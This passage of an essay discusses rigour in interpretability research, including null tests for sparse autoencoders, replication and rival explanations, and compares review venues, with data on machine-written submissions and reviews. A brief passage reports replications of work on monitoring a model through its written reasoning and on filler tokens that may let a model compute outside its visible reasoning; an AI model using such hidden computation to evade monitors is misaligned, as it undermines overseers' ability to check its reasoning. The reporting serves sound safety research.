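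They measured how much of the variation in a model's activations each version could reconstruct. They also tested whether changing features could edit one fact without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The reconstruction figures below are for one autoencoder design, and the editing scores are for another.

| Version | Variation reconstructed | Editing score |
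|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder stays near its random start | 79% | Up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 58% | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 60% | 0.63 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that its baselines match fully trained autoencoders. This is somewhat overstated. The best baseline can turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees during training, and its encoder learns freely. Two random directions in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a turn of 37 degrees allows a lot of learning. The baselines with a completely random part did clearly worse on both tests.

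The concept-detection results are harder to explain away. For each concept, such as sentiment or programming language, the researchers picked the single feature that best indicated it. In one comparison, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the version with a random decoder reached 70%, the same as the fully trained one, and the version with a random encoder reached 65%. The researchers point out that some of an autoencoder's tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. This is the selection problem again, since the best of 73,728 features should look fairly good whatever the autoencoder has learned.

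The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of autoencoders themselves, which seems right. If a new autoencoder beats these baselines by a wide margin, that will be better evidence for it than a high score alone.

### Whether exploratory work should be exempt

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates by stating what they want to explain, testing their method against random alternatives and reporting how uncertain the explanations are. The paper considers the objection that failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. It replies that many of the fixes so far, such as comparisons with random baselines, are themselves statistical, and that researchers keep reinventing them one method at a time.

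The paper says that its framework isn't meant for exploratory work, because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses. Most published exploratory papers still need null tests, though, because they also claim that a pattern exists. For example, authors can reasonably leave it to others to test whether high-low frequency detectors help a network find the edges of objects, but they need to test for themselves whether the neurons respond to a change in texture, since that is the finding.

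A null test doesn't require a hypothesis either. The researcher can mix units from a random network with units from the trained one and ask a colleague, who doesn't know which is which, to pick out the interesting ones. If the colleague picks just as many from the random network, the exploration has found nothing that depends on training.

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments for the curve detectors, none of which is a null test. This matters less than it would for an autoencoder, because several of the arguments concern the weights, and randomising all the weights would destroy any arrangement that training had produced. But a null test would still have been useful for the images the team generated by optimising a neuron's response, since readers can't tell how curved such images would look for an untrained neuron.

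### The same result, another model or another method

Researchers use "replicates" to mean quite different things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that experiments on neural networks are perfectly reproducible, because researchers can observe a network exactly and run the same experiment on it again. This is true in principle and gives interpretability an advantage over most sciences. It also means that a successful reproduction can prove very little, because any error in the author's code will recur when someone else runs it. Reading the notebooks that Distill encouraged is a good way to find such errors.

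A slightly harder test is to repeat the training with the same model and data, changing only the random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, the runs shared only 30% of them. An older autoencoder design was more stable than a newer one.

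The other 70% are not necessarily false. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an autoencoder's features as one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. A reviewer should therefore accept "we found a feature for legal language" more readily than "the model has exactly these features", and could ask whether an important feature reappears when the author trains a second autoencoder.

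Replication on another model is better evidence that a pattern is general. "High-Low Frequency Detectors" found similar neurons in three other image networks, so they are unlikely to be a peculiarity of InceptionV1. But if the method is faulty, testing another model may not reveal the fault. Pythia models with random weights produced readable features at several sizes, and counting each size as a replication would only have increased confidence in a mistake.

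Agreement between methods makes a result more reliable as long as the methods can fail separately. Artificially optimised images and the most strongly activating photographs both show what makes a curve detector fire strongly. They agree, but neither reveals much about its weak activations, and *Curve Detectors* found that most curves probably fall in that range. The weights are a different kind of evidence because a researcher can read them without choosing any photographs. The team's hand-built replacement neurons are better evidence still, because the team had to specify every weight and the result might not have detected curves.

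### The dispute over group operations

Careful work can pass all these checks and still leave the wrong impression. The conflicting papers by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, which both passed peer review, were about how small networks learn the rules of mathematical groups. A group is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them to get another, subject to a few conditions. Shuffles of a pack of cards are an example, because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. According to Lan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues reconciled the two papers in 2025.

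Settling the dispute required testing both explanations in the same experiment. Rerunning either paper's code would probably not have settled it, and neither would a null test, since both groups were studying networks that had really learned something.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains why such conflicts may be common. A network can contain two separate pathways that can each produce an answer on their own. A researcher who disables everything except the first pathway finds that the network still works, and concludes that this pathway is the mechanism. A colleague who keeps only the second has equally good evidence for concluding that the second is the mechanism. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help if both pathways are the same size.

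More specific interventions help. If the first pathway were the whole mechanism, disabling it alone should stop the network from working. When the network keeps working, both researchers learn that their explanations were incomplete. The experiment is easy to run, but researchers are less likely to think of it if each is testing only one explanation.

Rival explanations are a harder problem for exploratory papers than accidents or artefacts, because the pattern can be real and the intervention can have the predicted effect while another explanation fits just as well. A reviewer who knows of a rival explanation should name it and ask for an experiment that could distinguish the two. If nobody has thought of a rival yet, the author can hardly be blamed, but should describe the proposed explanation as sufficient rather than as the only one.

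### A checklist for a study with no hypothesis

Lan and colleagues list four common pitfalls in interpretability experiments and suggest a check for each. To test whether an explanation works only on the author's data, they recommend trying it on altered inputs and a different dataset. They want authors to report random or complete samples, including failures, to guard against cherry-picking. They also recommend running methods on random models or scrambled labels, and testing causal claims by intervening in the network.

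Some of their advice is specific to a method. A feature that seems to represent a concept may fail to fire for some examples of it, so authors should check how many it misses. In experiments that transfer activity from one prompt to another, the result can depend on which prompts are used, so authors should try several sets.

The checklist below adapts these suggestions to a study that began without a hypothesis, and adds items on shared materials and rival explanations. The estimates of computing needs come from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The other estimates are rough guesses.

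| What a reviewer should ask | What a good answer contains | Cost to the author |
|---|---|---|
| How did you choose the examples? | The number of units inspected, the rule for selecting them, and a random sample next to the best ones | Almost nothing if the author kept a record; a few days to label several hundred examples |
| What does the method find when there is nothing to find? | Results from a random network or scrambled labels, with the same selection of the best examples | As little as one run of the network; about 12 hours on one powerful graphics processor for each retrained autoencoder |
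| Can other people repeat it? | Code, weights, data and random starting numbers | Several days of tidying up; may be impossible if a company won't release the model |
| What happens if you change the part you describe? | Interventions on several sets of inputs, including cases where nothing should happen | Usually little computing on a small model, but days or weeks of careful design |
| What else could explain the pattern? | At least one rival explanation and a test on which it would predict something different | Little money and a lot of thought; sometimes a separate study |

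The question about how authors chose their examples should come first because it takes little effort to answer and affects how much the other answers are worth. Researchers who didn't count the neurons they examined can't easily reconstruct the number later, so a journal should announce the requirement to report it before people start their research.

Null tests can take more computing time than the table suggests. To calculate how unusual a score is, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds one to the number of random networks that score at least as well, and divides by the total number of random networks plus one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible result is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% threshold. Testing a probe on 20 networks takes little computing time, but an author who had to retrain an autoencoder for each would need about 240 hours, or ten days on one processor.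 It would be unreasonable to demand this of a student with a short paper, and one or two random networks would already reveal the worst problems.

Model weights are the hardest item for companies to share. Anthropic can't let every reviewer examine Claude, but it can repeat a central experiment on a public model, as Nanda did with Qwen for the July 2026 paper. Reviewers should accept such a replication as evidence that the method works on other models, and be more cautious about details that only the company can check.

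Lan and colleagues warn that a study can pass a checklist and give readers a false sense of rigour. They want guidelines to set minimum requirements and to change as researchers learn more. An author may also have a good reason to omit an item on a checklist. For example, it would be unreasonable to require an intervention on every neuron in a catalogue of a thousand. The author could test a random 20 and label the rest as unconfirmed, so that readers know to check any of those before building on it.

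## Workshops, journals and platforms that review such work today

Null tests and random samples protect readers only if somebody checks that authors have used them. Several venues now review interpretability papers without requiring a new method or a better benchmark score, so a researcher with a sound exploratory result has more venues to choose from than in 2020. But these venues rely on a limited number of expert reviewers, who are under strain because language models can now write a plausible paper in less time than an expert needs to read one.

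The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), and ICLR's track for blog posts were already reviewing work in 2026. The Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on AI alignment, began inviting submissions in September 2026. Lan and colleagues want a shared reviewing platform, but it is still a proposal. Second Look Research checks published AI safety work by repeating its experiments, but does not decide whether work is published.

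| Venue | What goes in | Who judges | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | Papers at any stage, including work under review elsewhere | Volunteer reviewers and area chairs | A poster, but no formal publication |
| TMLR | Original papers, including replications | An action editor and at least three reviewers | A journal article with public reviews |
| ICLR blog-post track | Posts about existing work, or about ideas that failed | Conference reviewers | A post on the track's website and an optional poster |
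| Alignment Journal | Papers with a general claim about AI systems | Editors and paid reviewers | An article with a second abstract by a reviewer |
| Continuous review (proposed) | Replications, critiques and partial results | Anyone who joins, including verified experts | A public record that people keep revising |
| Second Look Research | Experiments that others have published | The people who rerun them | Replication results |

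### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has met three times, at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. For the first meeting, the organisers invited software, models, datasets, negative results and explanations of existing work alongside ordinary papers. For the second, they accepted papers of four or nine pages and took "an expansive view" of what furthers the field (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). For the third, authors could submit work at any stage, even if the main conference had already accepted it or NeurIPS was still reviewing it (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

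The workshop matches papers with suitable reviewers better than a conference does. In 2025 the organisers asked people who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to volunteer as reviewers, so a paper on curve detectors was less likely to go to someone with a different specialism. Authors can also get comments on an unfinished project and still submit the final version to a conference or journal.

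They get much less credit, because the workshop doesn't formally publish anything. The organisers of the Alignment Journal also complain that workshops in general are expensive to attend and filter papers poorly, and filtering was about to become much harder.

### 801 submissions

The programme chairs of the 2026 workshop, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, later reported that submissions had risen from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026 (*An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, 2026). The last two meetings were only seven months apart. The chairs know the field well, but they often read an abstract three times and still couldn't tell what it claimed.

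The chairs ran two automatic screens before review began. One used Pangram, a commercial detector, to find abstracts that looked largely machine-written. The other searched every bibliography for invented references. One of the chairs then looked at each flagged paper and rejected it only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the fabrication was egregious. They rejected 59 papers this way and sent the other 742 to reviewers.

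The chairs later ran Pangram on every submission and every review. Pangram scores each passage of a text, and the chairs flagged any passage that scored above 0.75.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 801 |
| Papers with only one author | About 9% | 24% |
| Papers whose first author was also first author of another submission | About 6% | 19% |
| Reviews with at least one flagged passage | Almost none | Half |
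| Reviews flagged throughout | Almost none | 17% |

The number of single-author papers has risen from about 13 to nearly 200 since 2024, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase in submissions. One person was the first author of six submissions in 2026. Single-author papers and papers by people with several submissions also had more flagged text than average. The chairs don't try to estimate how much of the growth came from AI tools and how much from a young field attracting more people.

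The reviewers seem to have filtered fairly well. In more than 90% of the spotlight papers, Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the passages, and the share of flagged text was higher in each lower tier. The chairs had used Pangram to select abstracts for possible rejection, so we should expect a lot of flagged text in the 59 papers they rejected early, but that doesn't explain the pattern among the papers that went to reviewers.

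More worryingly, among papers that were clearly machine-written by Pangram's scores, machine-written reviews gave an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 for human-written reviews. These averages could differ because the two kinds of review covered different papers, so the chairs compared reviews within each of the 24 heavily machine-written papers that had received at least one of each kind. The machine-written reviews scored the same papers 1.38 points higher on average and also gave higher grades on all four components.

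This comparison rules out differences between the papers as the cause of the 1.38-point gap, but the reviewers may still differ. Someone who lets a language model write a review may also know less about the subject or have spent less time on it, and might be generous to every paper. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that language models give higher scores to machine-written work. The sample is also small, at twenty-four papers. Whatever the cause, organisers still have the problem that a weak paper has a better chance if it happens to get one of these reviews.

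### What the detector can't see

As Arditi and colleagues point out, Pangram measures writing style. Its score doesn't show who had the idea, ran the experiments or checked the results. A careful six-month study will get a high score if the researcher asks a language model to write it up, and a study invented entirely by an agent will get a low score if someone rewrites the text by hand.

It is unclear why heavily flagged papers did badly. Probably the research was worse and reviewers, irritated by the prose, also marked down some decent research. The chairs mention that writing help is especially useful to people whose first language isn't English, and a penalty for style would affect them too.

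The trend itself is harder to dismiss, because the same detector classified almost every review from 2024 as human-written. It therefore doesn't simply flag ordinary academic prose as machine-written. Pangram's chief executive supplied free credits for the analysis, which is a small reason for caution, but the chairs' other figures, on submissions and solo authors, don't depend on the detector.

The chairs asked for permission to print high-scoring abstracts as examples, and nearly everyone who had written one refused. People can have good reasons for not wanting to appear in an article about bad papers, but the refusals suggest that many of them would not have enjoyed defending their abstracts in public.

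### Why openness costs more when papers are cheap

Venues that welcome work at any stage used to receive few papers that their own authors didn't believe in, because even a poor paper took weeks to produce. An author can now get something that looks like a paper by giving an agent a one-line request, but a reviewer still has to read it.

At three reviews each, the 742 papers would have needed about 2,200 reviews, compared with about 430 for the 2024 submissions. The number of people who can judge an interpretability experiment has surely grown since 2024, but probably not fivefold.

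Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce readable features even from language models with random weights. An agent can therefore fill any number of papers with readable features that may mean nothing, which makes a short catalogue of features one of the easiest kinds of paper to fake unintentionally. A reviewer has to ask for a null test to find out whether any of the features are meaningful.

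If venues went back to demanding higher benchmark scores, this would mostly change the topics of unwanted papers more than it would reduce their number. The chairs observe that agents can already try things and improve on them without human help when the task is well defined, and raising a benchmark score is among the most clearly defined tasks in research. Requiring null tests would do more good. Agents can run those too, but the tests will improve the paper if they are run honestly.

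### TMLR's two questions

TMLR's written criteria suit exploratory work better than those of any large conference. According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, the decision depends on two questions:

1. Does accurate, convincing and clear evidence support the claims?
2. Would at least some individuals in TMLR's audience be interested in the findings?

If the answer to both questions is yes, editors should accept the paper even if its contribution is modest. The importance of *Curve Detectors* would have been hard to grade at ICML, but at TMLR the paper would have needed only a few interested readers, which it would certainly have had. Reviewers could then have spent their time on the evidence.

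At TMLR, an action editor, whose job is much like that of a conference's area chair, takes charge of each submission within a week and may reject it immediately. Otherwise the editor finds at least three reviewers, and the paper becomes public without its authors' names. Other researchers can volunteer to review it. According to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, reviewers don't recommend a decision until two weeks after the third review arrives, to keep an open mind during the discussion. Unlike at NeurIPS, authors may revise the paper as often as they need in that time.

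TMLR aims to reach a decision in about nine weeks, though it doesn't guarantee this, and papers of more than 12 pages take longer. It charges no fees and offers a web format with interactive figures, which suits image-heavy studies that are hard to fit into a PDF.

A journal that accepts modest papers gives readers more to sort through. TMLR partly makes up for this with certificates. The "Featured" certificate goes to papers that would probably have earned a spotlight or a talk at a leading conference. Editors can award the "Outstanding" certificate a year or more after publication, when they may know whether others have used the idea. This is a sensible way to judge whether an idea is fruitful, since nobody has to predict that to accept the paper.

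TMLR also accepts replications, and gives a certificate to those that add something, such as new baselines or analysis. But it rejects papers that merely re-implement an idea someone has already reproduced, so a second independent replication may have trouble getting accepted, even though it can be almost as informative as the first.

TMLR published more than 900 papers in 2024, up from 550 in 2023, and received about 150 submissions a month, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). At three reviews per submission, it needed about 5,400 reviews a year. TMLR had about 2,000 reviewers and by default asks each for no more than six reviews a year, so in theory it had roughly twice the capacity it needed.

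Interpretability researchers do publish in TMLR. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long joint paper with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, appeared there. But it isn't a report of an exploratory experiment, so its publication is little evidence of how strictly TMLR's reviewers follow the two questions when they assess, for example, a paper describing a set of unusual neurons.

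### A quota for authors

In a comment on the workshop chairs' post, someone writing on behalf of TMLR reported that single-author papers there had increased 13-fold in one year. TMLR responded by limiting how much each person can submit.

The simplest limit would count every paper in full against each of its authors, but then someone who contributed to ten large projects would reach the limit before someone who wrote three papers alone. Dividing each paper's count equally among its authors has the opposite fault, because two people who had each written a paper could add their names to each other's, and each person's total would still be one paper.

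*How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) proposes a rule between the two. A paper counts against each author as one solo paper divided by the harmonic number for the team's size, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to one over the number of authors. For two authors the harmonic number is 1.5, so the paper counts as two-thirds of a solo paper for each. If two people add their names to each other's papers, each person's total is four-thirds, compared with one if they had submitted alone.

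TMLR uses a generalised version of the rule, with limits that let a person submit two solo papers a year, or nine papers with nine authors each. A solo paper therefore uses half of its author's annual budget, and a nine-author paper uses one-ninth of each author's. After submitting one solo paper, a researcher has enough budget left for four nine-author papers (4/9) but not five (5/9). A team can't submit a paper if any of its members has run out of budget. Papers that the editor rejects without review still count towards the limit.

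Under the rule, researchers who trade authorship credits can submit fewer papers. Nine researchers can submit 18 solo papers between them in a year, but only nine if all of them sign every paper.

TMLR gives its reviewers twice the budget. This is a good idea because it gives the people who create the most work for reviewers a reason to do some of it. It might also tempt a few to submit machine-written reviews, as long as TMLR keeps them in its reviewer pool.

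A quota of two solo papers a year is plenty for careful exploratory work, but it would be tight for an independent researcher who wants to publish a series of short findings, like the articles in Distill's Circuits thread. The greater weakness is that a quota restrains only prolific authors and does nothing about a large number of new ones. About 81% of submissions to the 2026 workshop came from people who were first author of only one, so a limit of two first-author papers each would hardly have reduced the reviewing load.

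### Bans and public names

Other organisations try to hold authors responsible for what they submit. According to Arditi and colleagues, arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post their preprints, temporarily bans authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. The NeurIPS track for position papers and ACL, a conference on language processing, reject papers without review if they break the rules on machine-written text or cite papers that don't exist. Invented references are a good basis for penalties because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, whereas a score from a detector of machine-written text is always open to dispute.

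The chairs would prefer to publish every submission, including the rejected ones, under its authors' names once anonymous review ends. ICLR already does this and also releases the reviews. People who repeatedly submitted large amounts of careless work would then get a reputation for it. A reader replied that most authors in the current flood of submissions have no reputation to protect. That is probably too pessimistic, given how many authors refused to let the chairs print their abstracts, but the threat of a bad reputation does work better on people who hope for a career in the field.

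Publishing rejected papers can also hurt honest authors. A workshop that welcomes half-finished work should expect some of it to be wrong, and a student may not want a permanent public record of a rejected first attempt. TMLR has a gentler policy of keeping rejected papers public but anonymous unless the authors choose to reveal themselves. Papers that the editor rejects without review never become public. Anonymity protects beginners but removes most of the deterrent effect of public rejection.

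The chairs also raise the possibility of publishing detection scores next to each paper. That seems a mistake as long as the scores measure only style, because readers would take them for a judgement of the research.

### ICLR's blog posts

ICLR has run its blog-post track since 2022. Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues proposed it in *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions* to reward people who explain or criticise other researchers' papers. Authors originally had to write about a published ICLR paper that was not by them or anyone at their institution. Reviewers, who did not know the authors' names, were to look for clear teaching, new insights, and experiments that reproduced or extended the original.

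The founders asked for less polish than Distill did. They wanted to avoid posts that took more than 100 hours to make, and accepted only a simple text format with images and video. They also thought Distill had reached too few people because it wasn't attached to a large conference.

ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 is broader. Authors could review past work, reinterpret an existing technique, discuss problems such as reproducibility, analyse the effects of AI on society, or present "cool research ideas that you tried but did not work out." They no longer had to avoid conflicts of interest but had to declare them, and reviewers judged whether a post with a conflict was critical enough. Authors still could not use a post to advertise their own earlier papers.

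A post about Anthropic's failed work on handwritten digits would have suited this track well. More people might have seen the warning under a conference's name than in an informal update, and the researchers could have listed the post on their CVs.

The track has no obvious place for a positive exploratory finding. Someone who had just discovered the high-low frequency detectors would not be reviewing past work or reporting a failure. They could perhaps call the post a new perspective on an existing network, but the founders explicitly left new research to venues like Distill. The track therefore helps most with criticism and explanation, and leaves most original discoveries to other venues. It gives researchers a reason to answer one another, which ordinary conference papers rarely do. But it has only one deadline a year, so a post about a fault in a new method can be many months late.

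### The Alignment Journal's plan

The Alignment Journal is the most ambitious attempt to get better reviews by paying for them. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, have described a process that they expect to keep changing:

1. Authors post a preprint under their own names and submit the paper.
2. An editor decides whether it deserves review. Software helps by pointing out possible mistakes that an editor can check quickly.
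3. The journal announces the papers that pass, and any researcher can offer to review one or nominate someone else. Authors may suggest reviewers too, but the editor will typically invite at most one of them.
4. The reviewers write their reports and discuss the paper with the authors in private. They may use language models, but the journal gives them its own AI report only after they have submitted theirs.
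5. If the reviewers and editor accept the paper, one of the reviewers writes a second abstract for it. Authors can ask for changes, and can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording.
6. The journal publishes the paper with both abstracts and, by default, the reviewers' names.

One draft of the payment scheme pays a reviewer $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that sum if the review is excellent, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. Writing the reviewer's abstract earns another $300. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review submitted a week early would earn $600 ($500 + $100). An excellent review submitted two weeks early would earn $1,200 ($1,000 + $200), or $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the abstract.

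The organisers consider about $3,000 a paper reasonable because they estimate that a typical paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. That's a fair argument for a small journal, but a large conference could hardly spend at the same rate. The 742 papers that reached the workshop's reviewers would have cost more than $2.2 million.

The Alignment Journal tried a cheaper version of its review process for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. It offered up to $500 per reviewer and expected to spend about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers suspect they should pay for the whole exchange between reviewers and authors, though they admit that the conference's deadlines may explain the prompt first reports. When the journal reported this, it had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for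 their views on the scheme, so the trial is weak evidence that paying reviewers improves reviews.

The reviewers' abstracts are more convincing, because people can read the results. One ODYSSEY paper showed which randomly initialised networks behave almost like random functions. The paper's own abstract explained the theorem and how it might help measure the limits of interpretability. The reviewer added that the result was a fairly straightforward extension of known ones but still useful, and explained the paper's conjecture in plainer terms. Readers would want to know that when deciding whether to spend an afternoon on the paper. The journal asks reviewers to describe specific faults instead of just calling something weak. The organisers had expected arguments with authors but saw very few.

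These abstracts would be especially good for exploratory work because a reviewer could include details that a conference's acceptance decision leaves out. For example, a reviewer could write that the evidence for a set of neurons is strong in one network, that nobody has tried a second, and that the explanation is a guess.

### Limited automation

The organisers based their software plans partly on two large trials. At AAAI-26, another big AI conference, all 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review without a score. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, particularly for finding technical errors. About 47% of reviewers said the AI review had raised problems that people would struggle to catch, and 49% said it had missed things that people would notice. Only 14% changed their evaluation because of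 the AI review.

According to the Alignment Journal, the AI reviews were weakest on novelty and significance. They may therefore be more useful for exploratory papers than one would guess, if people use them only to check the evidence. For example, an AI review can help by pointing out a missing control, but people shouldn't use it to decide whether finding ten curve detectors matters.

In the other trial, ICLR used a language model in 2025 to check more than 20,000 reviews for vague or unprofessional comments and send private suggestions to the reviewers. About 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the new one 89% of the time. The Alignment Journal might try something similar later. For now it mainly wants software to find mistakes at the start and suggest reviewers whom an editor wouldn't think of.

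*Mirror* is a journal of interpretability research that language models carry out and write entirely by themselves. One reader of the workshop chairs' post wanted separate venues for heavily AI-assisted work, so that it would not have to go to mainstream ones. Such venues might reduce the load on human reviewers a little, but authors who want the credit that an ordinary publication brings would have no reason to submit to them.

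### What the journal would turn away

The Alignment Journal mostly doesn't want to publish exploratory interpretability. It says that a submission's main claim should remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The papers it will decline without review include interpretability results that report what someone found in a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish."

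*Curve Detectors* and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* would both fail this test. *Toy Models of Superposition* might pass, since its claim about how networks store features doesn't depend on one model. A paper on why autoencoders find readable features in random networks might also pass. The journal also invites negative results, including refutations of published work.

The organisers are entitled to choose a narrow subject, and a new journal with eight senior editors can't review everything. Their rule would also keep out most machine-written catalogues of features. But researchers have to find patterns before anyone can make general claims about them, and those who do that earlier work will still need to submit it to TMLR or the workshop.

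The journal is also more selective than TMLR about importance. It aims to publish only papers that are the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read now, and it tells authors whose papers are merely correct to submit elsewhere. It should therefore filter better than a conference, and the paid reviews should catch more errors. It doesn't fully solve the fairness problem, because the authors' names are on a public preprint.

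By September 2026 the journal had its senior editors, seven advisers and a first year of funding from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and NTT Research also supported it. It was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its reviewing has hardly begun, so nobody can yet compare its papers with a conference's.

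The Alignment Journal's published plans are to pay reviewers but not editors, even though Distill's unpaid editors burned out. The new journal's editors should have less to do, because it has operations staff, will not coach authors in design, and has decided against interactive articles. But they will still have to find reviewers, judge the quality of the reviewers' work for the bonuses, and settle arguments over the abstracts.

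### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where people would keep reviewing a piece of work for as long as anyone had something to add. They want to stop useful criticism from getting lost in chat servers and private messages.

A researcher would first post a claim with code and evidence, even if the work is unfinished. Other people could comment, attach a successful or failed replication, or continue the work. The platform would record who contributed what, much as GitHub does for software, so that people could show employers a portfolio of reviews and small results. When the same lesson came up repeatedly, users would write it up as a proposed guideline and debate it on its own page, citing the experiments. Auditors or conference reviewers could then consult these pages.

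The platform's most original part is a map of which claims depend on which others. Suppose a researcher claims that an early layer of GPT-Neo contains no prediction of the next word, because the logit lens shows nonsense there. That claim depends on the lens working on GPT-Neo. When nostalgebraist found in 2021 that the lens barely works on that model, the platform would have marked the claim as doubtful and alerted everyone following it. At present, readers have to come across the correction themselves.

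Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace these chains of claims and rerun code, with people checking the results. They also want to calculate each claim's probability from the claims it relies on. The warnings seem much more useful than the probabilities. Nobody knows how likely it is that features are directions, and a probability calculated from several such guesses would look more precise than it is.

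A platform like this could be much better than a conference at catching errors that appear only after publication and at putting rival explanations side by side, as with the two papers on group operations. Anyone could post, so it would not filter submissions, and quickly generated machine-written comments could bury the good ones as easily as they do elsewhere. Lan and colleagues intend the platform to complement peer review and say it's too informal to be a replacement.

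They acknowledge that the whole plan depends on active users, "which we have not gathered yet," and hope to test it through surveys and workshops. Volunteers who reviewed Alignment Forum posts made slow progress, which is discouraging. A portfolio would give people a better reason to contribute, but only once employers care about it, and they are unlikely to care about a platform that few people use. It would probably be easier to start by adding the map of claims to a site that already has readers, such as LessWrong or OpenReview, than by building a new community.

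### Groups that rerun experiments

Replication doesn't require a new platform if people are willing to do it as a job. Second Look Research ran a fellowship in summer 2026 for people to repeat AI safety experiments. According to Lan and colleagues, it also aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability work.

Second Look Research says many of its most interesting results so far have come from repeating old experiments on newer or more capable models. For instance, it found that Google's results on whether people can monitor a model through its written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, which is much stronger than the models Google tested. It also recommends repeating tests of "filler tokens", meaningless text that may let a model do extra computation before it answers.

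Conference reviewers check a paper once, against the models of the day, and almost never return to it, though a result about language models can go out of date within months. A replication group can retest the same question on each new generation of models. But it can't tell readers which of the thousands of new papers deserve attention, and it has to choose which papers to replicate. If it chooses famous ones, obscure papers will remain as unchecked as they are on the forums.

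Second Look Research thinks one well-placed researcher with enough money could probably rerun the important experiments on each new model release. That's plausible for tests of what models write, because anyone who can use a model can run them. Interpretability experiments are harder to rerun because they require the model's weights. To check a claim about the inside of GPT-5.5, the researcher would have to work with OpenAI. Otherwise, they would have to study an open model instead.
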